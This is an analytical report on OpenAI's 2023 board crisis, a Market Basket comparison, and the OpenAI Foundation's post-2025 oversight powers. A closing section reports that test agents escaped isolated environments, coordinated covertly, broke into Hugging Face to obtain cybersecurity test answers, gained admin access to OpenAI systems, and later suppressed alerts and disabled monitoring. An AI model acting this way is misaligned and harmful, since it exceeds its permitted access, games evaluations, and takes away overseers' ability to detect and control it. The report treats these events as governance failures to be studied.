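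Toner's reasoning follows from OpenAI's charter, which treats the organisation as a means of achieving its mission. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's leaders had therefore already accepted that the mission might require them to stop competing. Toner was probably right that the directors had no duty to save the business in all circumstances. But they did have to take care of the charity's assets, so they needed a strong reason to let its most valuable one collapse.

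That reason would have been that OpenAI under Altman was worse for humanity than no OpenAI at all. The directors had given employees no evidence for this, and Lightcap had told them in a memo that safety was not the issue. Even Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, did not accept the argument. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

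The remark may have briefly helped the board negotiate by weakening the executives' warnings. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But employees heard that the directors might let their work and jobs disappear without explaining why.

### Reasons to keep quiet

There is little direct evidence of why the directors gave no examples. Legal risk is one likely reason, because Altman could have sued them for defamation. He would probably have counted as a public figure under American law, so he would have had to prove that a statement was false and that the directors knew this or seriously doubted it was true. California also gives employers some protection when they tell staff in good faith why they dismissed a colleague. Describing events the directors had witnessed would therefore have carried a fairly low risk, though repeating the second-hand claims in Sutskever's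 memo would have been riskier. Altman was worried about lawsuits too, and texted Murati that he didn't know what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

The directors also had sources to protect, above all Murati. On Friday this was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but the directors were still free to describe what Altman had told them personally. Murati did not volunteer her part in the decision to the staff, and by Sunday night the board had decided to replace her. Naming her then would have looked like revenge and discouraged other employees from confiding in directors.

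Fear of retaliation against the people who had complained about Altman is a less convincing reason for the board's complete silence. After Friday, he had no authority over them unless he came back, and the board's silence made his return more likely. Their colleagues could still have turned on them, though.

The case against Altman was also hard to summarise. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). In a May 2024 interview, she said that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. Suppose there are six independent incidents, each with a 60% chance of being innocent. The chance that all six are innocent is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, but someone who hears of only one would still think it was probably innocent. The real incidents were not independent, because a chief executive who forgot about the board could have caused several of them.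 Still, the calculation helps explain why directors who knew of all the incidents were more certain than employees would have been after hearing a single example.

### The WilmerHale review

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of findings by WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers had hired to investigate the dismissal. The firm drew on interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the Friday announcement had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted "without a full inquiry" and without letting Altman respond, and that dismissing him was within their discretion but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

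Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the published summary doesn't show whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the directors. The lawyers found that the announcement gave the board's real reasons, which doesn't establish that those reasons were true. They also found that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal, but this doesn't settle much because a board rarely has to dismiss someone. Their description of the announcement as accurate is also odd, since the board had claimed a "deliberative review process" and the lawyers found that it had not conducted a full inquiry.

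McCauley testified that she questioned whether Taylor, who was overseeing the review, could be impartial about Altman (Heath, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Altman had proposed Taylor as a director months before the firing, and she recalled that Taylor may have mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson and colleagues).

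The new board published little more evidence for keeping Altman than the old one had for firing him, yet its decision held. Staff, Microsoft and the investors already wanted him to stay. A board most needs a persuasive explanation when the people it depends on dislike its decision.

### What the former directors have said since

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024, after the review had closed. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as accusing Altman of "withholding information", misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said all four directors had concluded they could not believe what he told them. In The Economist, she and McCauley argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

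The directors gave more detail in 2025 depositions, which the court unsealed before the trial. McCauley confirmed that at least six incidents had contributed to the decision. Altman has denied deceiving the board.

| What Altman allegedly did | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | The directors |
| Told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one | The directors, who heard the claim, and presumably the committee's records |
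| Did not tell the board about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India | The employee who told a director |
| Did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | The directors |
| Told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | Sutskever and McCauley, who denies saying it |
| Told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, who had screenshots, and Jason Kwon |

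The directors had some written evidence too. D'Angelo heard questions about the OpenAI Startup Fund at a dinner and emailed the board about them. From the replies, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman had also emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo's business clearly did not meet the directors' agreed test for a conflict. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun to supervise them more actively.

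### Whether an explanation would have changed minds

Murati and Sutskever knew more of the evidence than almost anyone except the independent directors, and both ended up supporting Altman's return. Both feared that OpenAI would collapse, and more evidence against Altman would not have removed that fear. Publishing examples also would not have given him a hearing, which he never had, or saved the share sale.

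But the directors did not need to persuade everyone. In the invented example where staff have a guaranteed job elsewhere and expect half of those who sign to follow through, leaving makes sense only if more than 80% sign, or more than 616 of OpenAI's 770 employees. By the same assumptions, the threat would not have been credible if about 130 of the 747 signatories had held back. Some employees who cared about safety might have held back if they had known that Altman had allegedly given the board false information about safety approvals. The board would have had to tell them on Friday or early on Saturday, before most of the staff had publicly taken his side.

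OpenAI's staff have not demanded Altman's removal over the evidence that has since come out. This is a poor guide to how they would have responded to that evidence in 2023, because the board has backed him ever since and employees have had no decision against him to support.

On the first day, the directors could probably have lawfully described two or three incidents they knew of firsthand and said that, in their judgement, they could no longer trust Altman. They could have added that they knew of no fraud or immediate danger, and that an outside law firm would examine the matter and hear Altman's side. The release of ChatGPT was a riskier example to use, because many employees were proud of the product and might not have cared that the board had not known it was coming. The GPT-4 approvals were a better example because they concerned safety and Altman had made his claim about them to the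 directors themselves. The directors would have needed to check the safety committee's records first, since Altman could have replied within hours.

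## Did the 2023 board lose through its position or its own mistakes?

A better public explanation might have gained OpenAI's directors more support, but it is unclear whether they could have won the dispute. One view is that any board in their position would have lost, because the staff, Microsoft and the investors all wanted Altman back and the nonprofit could not replace any of them. The other view is that the directors could have won but mishandled the dispute.

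If the board lost because of its position, careful boards facing this kind of opposition should lose about as often as careless ones, and people who knew the directors' reasons should still have opposed them. If it lost because of its mistakes, a board that prepares should be able to remove a popular chief executive and keep the staff at work. OpenAI's case alone can't settle the question, because its directors were in a weak position and also made mistakes.

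### What the directors got wrong

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced", meaning inexperienced "in board matters". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had not planned Altman's removal because it did not seem feasible until several directors had left. By then he had long wanted to remove Altman, but he had no plan for the days that would follow. The directors consulted nobody at Microsoft and gave the staff almost no reasons.

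The directors' most damaging mistake was probably appointing Murati without first making sure she would defend Altman's dismissal. Toner's complaint about Murati's passivity is therefore also a criticism of the board, because if Murati's support was so important, the directors needed to have it before they dismissed him. They had no other successor ready when she changed sides, and had to find Shear over a weekend.

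In their letter to the directors, staff wrote that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The signatories were hardly neutral, but they could judge this complaint for themselves after working under three chief executives in three days.

### What a careful board would still have faced

The staff's threat to leave did not depend on any of these mistakes. Microsoft already had its licence and chips, and it could have offered the same jobs after a perfectly run dismissal. The share sale would still have been at risk. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman and still turned against the decision, as one would expect if the board lost because of its position.

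Some of the board's mistakes also followed from its position. The directors needed all four of their votes, so each person they consulted could have prevented the decision. Nadella was in regular contact with Altman, so calling Nadella beforehand might have ended the attempt.

The need for secrecy is a better excuse for not consulting Microsoft than for the board's other failures. Lawyers and communications advisers have to keep their clients' secrets, so the directors could have used them to plan the following week, including what to tell the staff and whom to appoint if Murati refused. They could also have called Nadella on Friday morning, after signing the papers, and spent an hour asking what Microsoft needed to hear.

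### The choices left from 19 to 21 November

By the evening of Sunday 19 November the first talks had failed and the directors still had four broad options.

| Option | What the charity would have kept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm under Shear | Every legal power, the same directors, the models and the brand | Possibly losing most of the staff to Microsoft |
| Merge with Anthropic | A leadership that shared its safety concerns, but probably not its control | Microsoft's consent, and the staff |
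| Negotiate | Its legal powers, and whatever the directors could obtain on the board and an investigation | Altman and Microsoft could wait |
| Appoint successors and resign | Its legal powers and a board that Altman had not approved | Finding people whom the staff would accept |

The board still had the legal power to hold firm after Sutskever changed sides on Monday. With Altman and Brockman removed, it had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were a majority. They had to judge how many employees would really leave.

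A small calculation with invented numbers shows why Microsoft's job offer mattered so much to this choice. Let the outcome be worth 1 to the mission if the board holds firm and the staff stay, S if it settles, and F if it holds firm and the staff leave. If p is the chance that they stay, holding firm is better only if

p + (1 − p)F > S, which means p > (S − F)/(1 − F).

Suppose a settlement is worth 0.5. If departing researchers would scatter among several employers and lose months of work, F might be 0.3, and the directors should hold firm if they see more than a 29% chance that the staff will stay. If the researchers would all carry on together at Microsoft, under no duty to the mission, F might be 0, and the directors would need more than a 50% chance. Microsoft's offer therefore raised the threshold for holding firm, and it also made staff less likely to stay.

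The merger with Anthropic was never close to happening. Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and that Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, then joined a second call and were excited about it. He did not know what practical obstacles had ended the talks, or which side had approached the other.

After the transcript of Sutskever's deposition came out, Toner wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong to recall the other directors as supportive of a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post. Both were relying on memory two years later, and Sutskever said he could not definitely remember anyone advocating the merger. The directors may have been willing to hear the proposal without wanting to accept it.

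Merging with Anthropic would have fitted OpenAI's old promise to join forces with an organisation that shared its values, but it would probably have made the crisis worse. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the Amodeis had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. Staff who were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft had little reason to stay and work for the Amodeis. Anthropic might have acquired OpenAI's models and computing contracts without most of its researchers. Employees could also have questioned Toner's motives because of her October paper. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Daniela Amodei's husband. That connection is distant, but people who already distrusted the board would probably have treated it as significant.

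Making Dario Amodei chief executive without a merger would have left the charity in control and apparently would not have needed Microsoft's consent. But the board would still have had to ask the staff to accept the leader of a rival company.

The best result the directors could have negotiated was an agreed departure, in which Altman left and asked the staff to stay. He seems to have considered leaving. In the texts that Field describes, he told Murati on the Sunday night that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", but he was writing to an ally and may not have meant it as an offer. The directors could have offered him a promise not to sue and a statement that they knew of no fraud. But once Microsoft had jobs for everyone, he had less reason to accept, and the employees had their own demands.

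The directors could have preserved more when they resigned. Their last important power was to choose their successors, and the staff had named two people they would welcome in their letter, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. The board could have appointed both on Monday and then resigned, which would have met the demand for new directors and let Taylor and Hurd investigate before anyone decided whether Altman should return. The staff might have refused to wait, but walking out on directors they had asked for would have been harder. Under the actual settlement, Altman returned before the investigation.

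### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, went through a similar reversal nine years earlier, with no charity involved. It had 71 stores, 25,000 non-union employees and $4.6 billion in revenue. Nine members of the Demoulas family owned it. In 2013 one of them switched sides, which gave control of the board to the branch of the family that held 50.5% of the shares. On 23 June 2014 the board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other branch.

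The case study *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) describes the staff's response. On 18 July most of the 200 head office workers, 300 warehouse workers and 65 drivers walked out, demanding that he return. They made up about 2% of the workforce at most, but without them the stores received almost no deliveries from the company's warehouses. Store employees picketed in their own time and asked customers to shop elsewhere. Within two weeks sales had fallen by more than 90%.

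The board and its two new chief executives fired eight managers, set two deadlines for returning to work and held job fairs to find replacements, but none of this worked. On 27 August, after nearly six weeks, the controlling branch agreed to sell its 50.5% stake to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he went back to running the company. Ton and colleagues say the stores stayed open throughout, while a former director later testified that they all eventually closed. The difference hardly matters, because sales were down by 90%.

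The owners of Market Basket had clear legal control, a majority of the shares and their own money at stake, and they still gave way. The shareholders of Saatchi & Saatchi had a similar experience. So this kind of defeat can happen without nonprofit ownership. This counts against Fan and Nguyen, who blame OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit for the friction on its board and the "management coup" that followed.

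Nonprofit ownership may still have weakened OpenAI's board. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in a typical start-up sit on its board and help hire and fire senior managers. Such a board dismisses someone only with the main funders' support. OpenAI's founders kept investors off the board to protect its independence, which also left the directors without powerful allies.

The charity also had no comparable way to be paid for giving in. Demoulas's cousins had been trying to sell part of their holding since 2010, so the $1.6 billion they received was partly what they wanted. OpenAI's directors owned nothing they could sell and could make concessions only by giving up some of the board's independence.

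A year before the 2014 board dismissed Demoulas, nearly every store director warned it in writing that removing him would seriously damage the company. The board still replaced him with two outsiders, one from a rival supermarket group and the other from the electronics chain Radio Shack, and dismissed two of his most senior colleagues by email. Several more managers quit within a day. These look like mistakes, and events eleven years later suggest that they mattered.

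### Market Basket in 2025

Demoulas lost his job again in September 2025, and this time the board prevailed. He was the founders' grandson and not himself a founder, but his staff had shown an attachment to him that few founders could match. The dispute was now with his three sisters, who together owned 60% of the company to his 28%, according to The Boston Globe's *What’s happening inside Market Basket?*

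Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who upheld the dismissal in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, describes how the board prepared for it. From 2019 the sisters brought in three outside directors, who spent years trying to work with Demoulas and in August 2024 gave him a written list of their concerns. The following April they heard from two separate sources that his lieutenants were pressing employees to be ready to take sides if anything happened to him. The directors hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements. They also formed a committee that left out the one director they expected to tell Demoulas.

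In late May they suspended him, his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law with pay while the law firm investigated, and all three directors spoke to the press that day. Existing executives ran the business. After a 36-page report and a failed mediation, the board dismissed Demoulas and made the finance chief interim chief executive. The finance chief had worked there for more than 40 years, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Market Basket names Chuck Casassa president*. His successor, Casassa, had started at the company at 14, bagging groceries.

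Demoulas fought his removal. A website set up by his publicist's firm posted the directors' contact details, and they received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees until the company obtained an injunction. No walkout on the scale of 2014 followed, and Laster found that the company was performing well. Boston 25 News reports that Demoulas decided not to appeal but still calls his removal unjust.

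Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Market Basket ruling, credits the directors' independence and their patient, documented process. These explain why the directors won in court, but OpenAI's directors never lost in court. Market Basket's board had already prevailed in practice before the judge ruled, because the staff kept working.

Careful fact-finding doesn't explain that. One director admitted he had not tried to verify the reports of a planned walkout, and another had repeated a damaging remark to a newspaper without knowing who had told him about it. The law firm that investigated Demoulas was also the directors' counsel. Critics faulted OpenAI's board for much the same reliance on second-hand evidence.

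The difference was probably that the board had people who could run the company and had suspended those most likely to organise a walkout. At OpenAI, the interim chief executive was the first to sign the letter, and Altman had asked her in the Sunday night texts whether it was time to send it to the board. He was discussing how to use the letter with the person running the company for the board, though this doesn't show that he organised it. Suspending Altman pending an outside inquiry, instead of dismissing him, would also have given employees a reason to wait.

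Other differences had nothing to do with preparation. Owners with 60% of the shares backed Market Basket's directors and removed the dissenting director that August. The company could promote people who had worked in its stores for decades, whereas few people can lead a top AI lab. Most importantly, no rival had offered to hire Market Basket's whole workforce. Employees may also have been unwilling to go six weeks without pay again, or may have cared less about a dispute that seemed unlikely to lead to a sale of the company.

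So it seems a board can remove a chief executive even after his staff have forced his return once. But preparation would have helped OpenAI's directors less, because it could not have removed Microsoft's offer or given them an owner's backing. A well-prepared board would probably still have failed to make Altman's dismissal last, but it would have had a much better chance of keeping some of its members and making him wait for the result of an investigation. The directors lost mostly because of their position, though their mistakes explain much of why they lost so quickly and got so little in return.

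### Whether the reversal was a good thing

People who see the reversal as a defeat for public-interest oversight point to who overruled whom. Three of the four directors had no equity in OpenAI, and all of them had a legal duty to the mission. They had concluded that they could not believe the person in charge of a technology that OpenAI itself considered dangerous. Most of those who forced them to back down stood to lose money, and almost none of them had seen the evidence. If people with a financial interest can reverse any decision that costs them enough, oversight will fail in the cases OpenAI's founders created it for. Leff, who defends the nonprofit model, accepts that the reversal "calls into question" whether the model can protect a social mission.

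Shivon Zilis, the former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the episode changed how she saw the Microsoft deal. According to Robertson and colleagues, she took Nadella's remark that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI to mean complete control, and called it "terrifying".

Others see the board's defeat as a reasonable check on directors who were making a serious mistake. No shareholder or member could vote them out, so four people could put the whole organisation at risk based on a memo they had barely checked, without hearing from the man it accused. On this view, the employees' objections reflected more than self-interest, since they knew the work, many had joined because of the mission, and some who worried about safety thought the board was about to push the research into Microsoft's hands. A board that depends on other people's consent has to persuade them, which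 protects everyone against directors who are sincere but wrong. The charity also kept its legal powers after the crisis.

This second argument is a strong criticism of how the directors acted but a weaker defence of the result. A good check should stop bad decisions more often than good ones, and the share sale, the job offer and the fear of collapse would have put the same pressure on a board that was right about Altman. The staff might have reacted differently to clear proof of something like fraud, so needing their consent probably offers some protection in extreme cases. It offers much less when the board's complaint is that it can't supervise the chief executive, because the evidence for that is mostly visible only to the directors.

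Market Basket's history after 2014 supports both sides. Under Demoulas it grew from 71 stores to 90 and from $4.6 billion in revenue to almost $8 billion, so the staff and customers who brought him back were right about how well he ran it. But the 2014 board said it dismissed him for "failure to provide information to the Board", and at the trial over his second dismissal he admitted that he had not provided what it asked for. The outside directors who removed him in 2025 had much the same complaint. Murati testified that the problems she had raised about Altman, including a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, continued after he returned to OpenAI. Her colleagues were in a good position to judge whether they wanted to work for him, but most had no way of knowing what he told the board.

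## What the OpenAI Foundation can enforce since the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, kept its legal powers through the crisis of November 2023 but gave up many of them two years later. It now appoints the directors who oversee the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, instead of managing the business directly. The Foundation still makes the final decisions on safety and on a few changes to the company's structure.

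### The Foundation's legal rights

These rights appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for the state's promise not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

| Right | Terms | What it depends on in practice |
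|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Only the Foundation can appoint them, and it can remove them | Foundation directors who are willing to replace them |
| Blocking structural changes | The company needs written approval for a merger, a major sale of assets or a new mission | Refusing deals that the company may need |
| Putting the mission first on safety | The company's directors may consider only the mission | What they think the mission requires |
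| Halting a release | A Foundation committee can stop a model even if it meets the company's own standards | Learning of the danger in time |
| Information | The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives what its directors receive | Managers telling the directors |
| Staff and resources | The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation asking for them |

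The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of shares, Class N, so this power doesn't depend on the size of its 26% stake. Only the Foundation's board can give those shares up. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake, 27% according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), but cannot appoint directors.

Shareholders can still remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's support would take about 90% of the other shares, so investors could not do it without Microsoft. This would become easier if the Foundation's stake shrank.

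The mission-only rule on safety and security removes PBC directors' usual duty to balance profit against purpose, but it doesn't require caution. A director who believes that a new model will speed up medical research could vote to release it early and cite the mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In the same article, Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University argues that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

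OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security. Testing a dangerous model presumably counts, but lobbying against a safety law or signing a funding deal that commits the company to rapid growth might not.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general required at least two such directors.

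If the Foundation's board still decides by majority, it would need six votes to replace the company's directors. At least four of those votes would have to come from the nine members, including Altman, who also sit on the company's board.

Directors who serve only the charity would also find it harder to dismiss Altman now. In November 2023, four of the charity's directors could dismiss him by signing a document. A company's board normally appoints and dismisses its chief executive, and Kolter and Christiano have no vote on OpenAI Group's board. The people who would decide today also have duties to the company's shareholders.

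Shared directors hear what the company's board hears, so they should know more about the business than Toner and McCauley did. Managers may also speak more freely to people who also advise them, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. But when the company's interests conflict with the Foundation's, these directors have to overrule a decision they may have made themselves.

The attorneys general tried to limit this conflict by requiring annual training for anyone who serves on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

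Ellen Aprill, a lawyer Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most usable power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. The committee can halt a release without a vote of the full board. The company also agreed to sign a contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. The Foundation's board could narrow those powers if it gave California's attorney general advance notice.

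The best available evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony that it twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted. Without dates, it is unclear whether the delays came before or after the restructuring. Because managers went along with the requests, nobody knows what would happen if they resisted an order from the committee to halt.

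Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker writes that an internal group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that the SSC can intervene. The committee's members therefore rely heavily on assessments by people who work for Altman. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team, which it closed shortly before its most serious known safety incident.

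The committee's members are all part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the Foundation doesn't have to do itself, but he left out its duty to supervise the company's safety work.

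If the Foundation and the company disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could already use this right to solve much of the shortage of oversight staff, so the shortage looks more like the board's choice than a limit on its powers. Employees on loan from the company might still worry about their careers there, which is one reason for proposals to give the committee its own staff.

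Little has changed publicly since September. The Foundation has hired more people this year, but there is no sign that any of them work on oversight. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, were supposed to stay in isolated environments while OpenAI measured their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days.

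The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

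OpenAI's staff had several warnings, which Not For Private Gain collected from the company's reports and the press. In May a team noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement.

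It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of these warnings. Kolter is entitled to whatever information the company's directors receive, but this helps only if managers inform the directors. Staff who saw no need to stop the tests had little reason to alert the board. The committee probably had enough legal power to intervene, because it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but it could use that power only if it knew about the warnings. If it did know, it apparently let the tests resume.

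After the attack, OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation. In August, the company promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after making that promise. It is unclear whether the committee asked for the slowdown or approved the restart.

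OpenAI also classified its next model, Astra, as having critical hacking capabilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The company had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, so that the necessary safeguards would be in place, but it had not done so when Not For Private Gain checked in September. The SSC had an obvious opportunity to insist on the update first, but the public can't tell whether it tried.

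Monitoring problems also continued. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

A stronger Foundation might not have prevented the attack. Anthropic and Meta, which have different governance, also found that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But a committee with its own technical staff could at least have asked in June whether anyone was monitoring the tests.

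### A $167 billion stake in one company

In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation reported holdings worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. The New York Times report on the filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), adds that the Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025.

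The Foundation could use this wealth to hire its own experts and lawyers, which could make it more independent. Fifty specialists at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, or 0.03% of its holdings. Most of the money is in shares, but the Foundation evidently has cash too. It approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. So a lack of money doesn't explain the apparent lack of oversight staff.

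But the Foundation also has a lot to lose if the share price falls. If halting a major model cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion, roughly 340 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, in a safety decision. In practice, though, a director might sincerely believe that reducing the Foundation's future grants would harm humanity, and therefore treat the loss as relevant to the mission.

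The Foundation's rights to more shares could add to this pressure. It receives them only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which takes average growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the SSC a reason to favour speed. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a 15-year target, so the incentive matters more for a long pause or a lasting policy of caution.

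In OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor presented the financial link as a strength, arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. This is a good argument about grants but a much weaker one about oversight, because the Foundation's duty to the mission may require it to limit the company's success.

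The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify its assets. Selling ordinary shares would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares. It would weaken the Foundation's control somewhat, by leaving it with fewer votes to oppose shareholder attempts to remove directors. Selling a large stake might also lower the share price.

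The Chronicle compares OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls drug companies and uses its stake in them to fund research. Critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. If they are right, a charity can depend on one company's profits and still be reasonably independent, and the bigger problem is that OpenAI's foundation and company share directors. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no minimum annual payout. A private foundation with the same assets would have to distribute 5% a year, or about $8 billion.

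### What the attorneys general can enforce

California and Delaware both supervise the Foundation as a charity, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. In principle, either state could act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win in court, the state would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, which would be difficult because the mission is so broad.

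OpenAI's agreement with California adds duties that are easier to check. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in its own rights. It must also pay for experts the state hires to review these changes. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

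Notice under the agreement gives California time to prepare a legal challenge, but no veto. The agreement sets no fines for violations, and it lets the company's board decide which directors have relationships that could compromise their judgement.

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because little about them is public. It saw possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to provide staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It judged one of the remaining four partly met, one uncertain, and two not yet due. Christiano's appointment has since met one of those two, the requirement for a second Foundation-only director.

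A harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to do so and failed. Kolter's later testimony is also modest evidence against his claim. Aprill's view is easier to defend. She told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

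When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and said it was better off with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano fits that description, but he is one of eleven directors.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, though not for breaking the agreement. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua.

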